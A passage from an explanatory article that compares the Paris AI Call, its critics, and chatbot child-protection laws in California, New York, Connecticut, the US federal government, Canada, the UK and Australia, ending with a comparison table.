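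In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is close to the Call's aims. China's absence from the Call may therefore have more to do with who was invited to the Paris meeting, which its leader did not attend, than with disagreement. Google and Meta, which were not among the seven companies at the meeting, may be absent for the same reason. Both signed the stricter Seoul commitments in 2024, so they do not object to voluntary promises as such.

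Germany and Italy are also missing from both lists, which leaves Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom as the only possible G7 signatories. The absence of Google and Meta matters less for models offered in the EU than elsewhere, because the AI Act applies there whether or not the companies sign. A common format for test results is much less useful without Google's results, and an alert system is much less complete if the American government takes no part.

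### CeSIA's criticism

Stanciuc reported the next day that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit working on major AI risks, criticised the Call for lacking enforcement power. The signatories set no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk. Without a shared limit, two companies could find that their models give a beginner the same amount of help with a biological weapon and publish the same result, and both would keep their promises even if one released its model and the other did not.

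Before the Paris meeting, CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* had argued that companies would abandon, get round or ignore voluntary principles. It called instead for common "red lines" that no developer may cross and an international body to check compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), which CeSIA supports, argues that separate national rules cannot manage a technology that crosses borders. It asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, less than two months after the Paris meeting.

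The comparison with nuclear energy has limits, which CeSIA partly accepts. Inspectors can weigh uranium, whereas anyone who obtains a model can copy it in minutes. But training a frontier model takes large data centres, which inspectors could visit to compare a company's records with the electricity and chips it used. They would find it much harder to establish what a finished model can do.

The Call's weak wording may have made it easier for ten companies to sign, but the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, did not join. Defenders of the Call could argue that a binding treaty would take years and that a voluntary text was available now, but this argument would be stronger if either government had joined.

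SaferAI, another French organisation, and LawZero, which Bengio founded, worry about the same risks as CeSIA but signed the Call. This does not mean that they reject CeSIA's criticism, since a group can sign a first step without thinking it sufficient. Macron's office does not appear to have replied to CeSIA by early December.

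## How other governments protect children from chatbots

Macron told Les Echos that France would push "the Americans, the Canadians, and others to do as we do". Some of them had already gone further than France in regulating chatbots. California and New York had passed laws banning certain chatbot behaviours towards children, Australia had binding codes that cover AI companions, and Canada had a bill in committee. France had the EU's general rules and a voluntary charter for companies.

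### California

California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that talk only about the game, and voice assistants that form no relationship with the user. The talking bear would probably count as a companion, since it remembers the child's name and says it will be lonely.

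California's SB 243 requires a company to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The company also needs a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and it must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

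These limits are weak. A teenager could talk to a companion chatbot from dinner until bedtime and see only one reminder, and may avoid even that by giving a false year of birth. The law does not forbid a chatbot from making a child dependent on it. Companies may also be unsure whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

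In October 2025, the month he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept companion chatbots away from children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Hardly any company could show that its chatbot met this standard, because the model composes each answer afresh. In his veto message, which the California Legislature later quoted in an analysis of the bill, Newsom said he wanted an approach that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether".

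He promised another bill, and on 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lists 14 behaviours that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent when the user is under 18. Among other things, a chatbot should not:

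- claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- express romantic interest in the child
- claim to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discourage breaks, or suggest that the child needs to come back often
- use praise out of proportion to the context
- discourage the child from taking a health or safety worry to a suitable adult

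This is a use ban, and it is more precise than Article 14 of the proposed EU KIDS Act. A prosecutor would not have to show that simulated romance is likely to make children dependent, because the law already names it. The words "reasonable measures" also allow for the technology's unpredictability, so a company would not automatically break the law if its bear pleaded with a child once.

The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. Push notifications and memory of earlier conversations are off, and use is limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. If Inès lived in Los Angeles, these defaults would prevent Léo from messaging her at ten at night or talking to her for more than two hours a day. The memory rule has an exception for user preferences, including "educational settings", which might let a maths tutor remember a pupil's level. The rule is looser for 16- and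 17-year-olds.

A company can ask the phone's operating system for the user's age bracket to find out whether the user is a child, or it can give everyone the children's version. Neither method normally requires an adult to show an identity card, but the first is only as accurate as the age someone entered when setting up the phone.

If a company sees a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child direct access to a crisis helpline. The text therefore lets the company offer the helpline without notifying a parent, although Lecher describes the rule as a duty to alert parents. This option may protect a child whose parents are contributing to the child's distress.

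Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent fault affecting 20,000 children could therefore cost $100 million. Families can sue too, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors but sets no date for the deletion, so it would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, the default for California laws. Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. In the first half of that year, companies may therefore not be required to provide either the old break reminders or the new time limits for children.

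### The other states

At the start of September 2026, 12 US states had laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in California, New York and Hawaii were in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Ten add protections for minors, such as limits on sexual content and emotional manipulation. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), so many more laws may follow.

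Connecticut's law comes closest to the literal meaning of Macron's "if there is a risk". It forbids companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The wording resembles that of the bill Newsom vetoed. Although written as a use ban, the law could work as an age ban, because a cautious company might decide that it can never rule out a harmful answer and exclude everyone under 18.

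On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The state's earlier companion law had no special protections for minors. Under the new law, a chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person with emotions, encourage secrecy or use flattery. The state attorney general can sue for damages and ask for the chatbot to be shut down and data to be destroyed. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of California's new duties.

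Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. A chatbot that tells a nine-year-old she has asked a great question is arguably flattering her, though a teacher might say the same. California's test of disproportionate praise handles this case better.

McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are also trying to influence the definitions in safety rules so that some of their main products are exempt. An exemption for general assistants would matter a great deal because it would cover ChatGPT.

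### The federal government

The US Congress had passed no law on children and chatbots by early December 2026. Two Senate bills take very different approaches. The CHATBOT Act, which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would require companies to let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications, according to Ambrose. The GUARD Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

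In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Such an inquiry can lead to enforcement but does not itself ban anything.

President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, as Levy notes. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. The chatbot laws are therefore politically safer than state laws on frontier models, though the exception would not stop a company from suing.

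A company challenging a state law would probably invoke the First Amendment, as Character Technologies did when Megan Garcia sued it. Rules on what a chatbot may say, such as New York's ban on flattery, are most vulnerable to this argument. A state could more easily defend a limit on notifications as a rule about product design.

Macron would find US state governments more willing partners on protecting children from chatbots than the federal government, which also stayed out of the Paris Call. California and New York have laws that are more specific than anything France has, and he could reasonably ask the EU to copy parts of them.

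### Canada

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would ban social media accounts for under-16s and set separate requirements for chatbots. *Canada's social media ban also takes aim at AI chatbots* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the bill with Australia's narrower age limit, although Australia regulates chatbots under other rules.

Canada's proposed age limit of 16 would not apply to chatbots. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* says the limit is intended for social media, and that chatbot companies would have to build in protections for children and reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) lists posing as a human or a doctor and encouraging self-harm among these behaviours.

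The bill also covers manipulative techniques that encourage emotional attachment "leading to social withdrawal". This test is harder to meet than the one in the KIDS Act. If Inès lost sleep over Léo but still saw her friends every weekend, a Canadian regulator might have no case. A European regulator would only need to show that Léo's design was likely to make minors dependent.

The Canadian bill is stricter than California's law on how chatbots must handle a crisis. If a user says she wants to kill herself or someone else, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct her to a service where a person is available at that moment. DLA Piper considers this requirement almost certainly a response to the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It could save lives, but some teenagers may stop mentioning suicide if chatbots cut them off whenever they do.

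A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law. It could fine a company up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and courts could impose up to 5% for the worst offences. Companies would have to publish safety plans. The law would also allow accredited researchers to get access to company data, which is voluntary under the Paris charter.

The main dispute is over the plan to ban under-16s from social networks first and consider exemptions later. A network could ask the Digital Safety Commission for an exemption by showing that it protects children well enough. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, objects that the bill has no criteria or timetable for exemptions and that the Commission does not exist yet. He quotes a Conservative MP, Jacob Mantle, who said that by the government's own estimates the regulator would need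 12 to 18 months or more to start operating. In the meantime, millions of adults might have to prove their age, some of them on networks that are later exempted.

Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary suggested to the parliamentary committee delaying the ban until the Commission can examine safety plans, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). A delay would answer much of Geist's objection and help the government in court, since a blanket ban could fail on freedom of expression grounds, as the French one did in August.

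In early December, the committee had one day of testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority, so the bill will probably pass. But regulations still have to define which chatbots it covers, and DLA Piper said in June that the bill could take years to come fully into force.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from material such as pornography and encouragement of suicide. Parliament wrote it mainly for social networks and search engines. In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, explained that it also covers a chatbot if users can share their chatbots or its output with other users, if it searches several websites, or if it can produce pornography.

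The same conversation can therefore fall inside or outside the Act, even though the difference doesn't matter to the child. If a 13-year-old talks to a character that another user created and shared, the service has to protect her from encouragement to self-harm. If the company wrote the character itself and users can't share anything, the Act may not apply. This distinction makes sense for a law about what people post online.

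The Act lets Ofcom fine the services covered up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In November 2025, Ofcom fined a small AI company £50,000 because its nudification site lacked proper age checks.

In February 2026 Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, promised to close the gap by bringing all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would cover a chatbot that encourages suicide, which is a crime in Britain, but not one that encourages dependency by telling a child it missed her. The proposed ban on chatbots that are mainly sexual or romantic would come closer to regulating dependency, but a company could try to avoid it by describing a romantic chatbot as a "wellbeing coach".

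Britain regulates the content of chatbot conversations much more firmly than the relationships children form with chatbots. Broader rules may take some time because Burnham's government wants an international agreement first.

### Australia

Australia has the best-known age ban, which since 10 December 2025 has required large social networks to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no fines. The latest French draft lets parents give permission, which the Australian ban does not.

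Stand-alone chatbots come under a separate set of codes rather than the age limit. Industry groups wrote the codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, made them binding. Since March 2026, companies offering AI companions have had to keep them from having sexual conversations with children or encouraging self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, and riskier services have to check users' ages. The maximum fine is the same. In October 2025, the Commissioner had already legally required four companion companies, including Character Technologies, to explain how they protect children.

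The codes mainly ban harmful content. A companion chatbot that avoids such content but begs a child not to leave could comply with them.

Companies closed 4.7 million accounts as an early result of Australia's age limit, but these belonged to fewer than 4.7 million children. The country has only about two million people aged 10 to 15, so many children must have had several accounts, and some accounts were probably dormant. The figure also leaves out children who opened a new account the next day.

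In March 2026 the eSafety Commissioner reported that a substantial number of under-16s still had accounts, and she was investigating several of the largest platforms. The first months show that a government can make companies close accounts on a huge scale, but that many children stay online anyway. The effect on mental health is still largely unclear, because mental health takes longer to change and many other things affect it. It is also unclear whether children who lost their social media accounts now spend more time with chatbots.

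### How close any of them comes to prior authorisation

None of the four countries requires a public authority to approve a chatbot before children can use it. California comes closest. From July 2027 a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. From 2029 an outside auditor must also examine a new companion before its public launch, and again every two years.

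This is roughly the "pre-audit" that Macron mentioned in Les Echos, without the "pre-certification". The auditor reports on whether the company has followed the law but cannot block the product. The company chooses and pays the auditor, though it may not tie the fee to the result. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. The Berlin company that makes Léo would therefore have to obey the list of forbidden behaviours, but no outsider would check beforehand that it did.

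Canada's bill includes something like prior authorisation for social networks, but not for chatbots. A network could not give accounts to under-16s until the Digital Safety Commission had approved its safeguards. If Parliament extended that system to chatbots, Canada would have much of the authorisation that Macron called for in New York.

| Rule | What it forbids or requires | Whom it binds | Enforcement | Kind of ban | Status in early December 2026 |
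|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | AI disclosure, a suicide protocol, and break reminders for known minors | Companion chatbots | Private lawsuits | Mostly safety duties | In force |
| California, SB 1119 | 14 behaviours towards under-18s; time limits and risk assessments | Companion chatbots | Prosecutors and families | Use ban | Main duties from July 2027; audits from 2029 |
| Connecticut | Offering minors a companion foreseeably capable of listed harms | Companion chatbots | State law | Use ban that could work as an age ban | Starts in 2027 |
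| New York | A dozen unsafe features for under-18s | Companion chatbots | Attorney general | Use ban | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| US Congress, GUARD Act | Offering AI companions to minors | Companion chatbots | Federal law | Age ban | Not enacted |
| Canada, Bill C-34 | Requires companies to reduce harmful content and behaviour | Chatbots chosen by regulation | New commission; fines | Closest to a use ban | In committee |
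| UK, Online Safety Act | Requires protection from illegal content and content harmful to children | Some chatbots, depending on how they work | Ofcom; fines | Mostly a duty of care | In force |
| Australia, codes | Sexual and self-harm content for children | AI companions and other services | eSafety Commissioner; fines | Use ban, with some age checks | In force |
| Australia, age limit | Accounts for under-16s | Large social networks, not stand-alone chatbots | eSafety Commissioner; fines | Age ban | In force |
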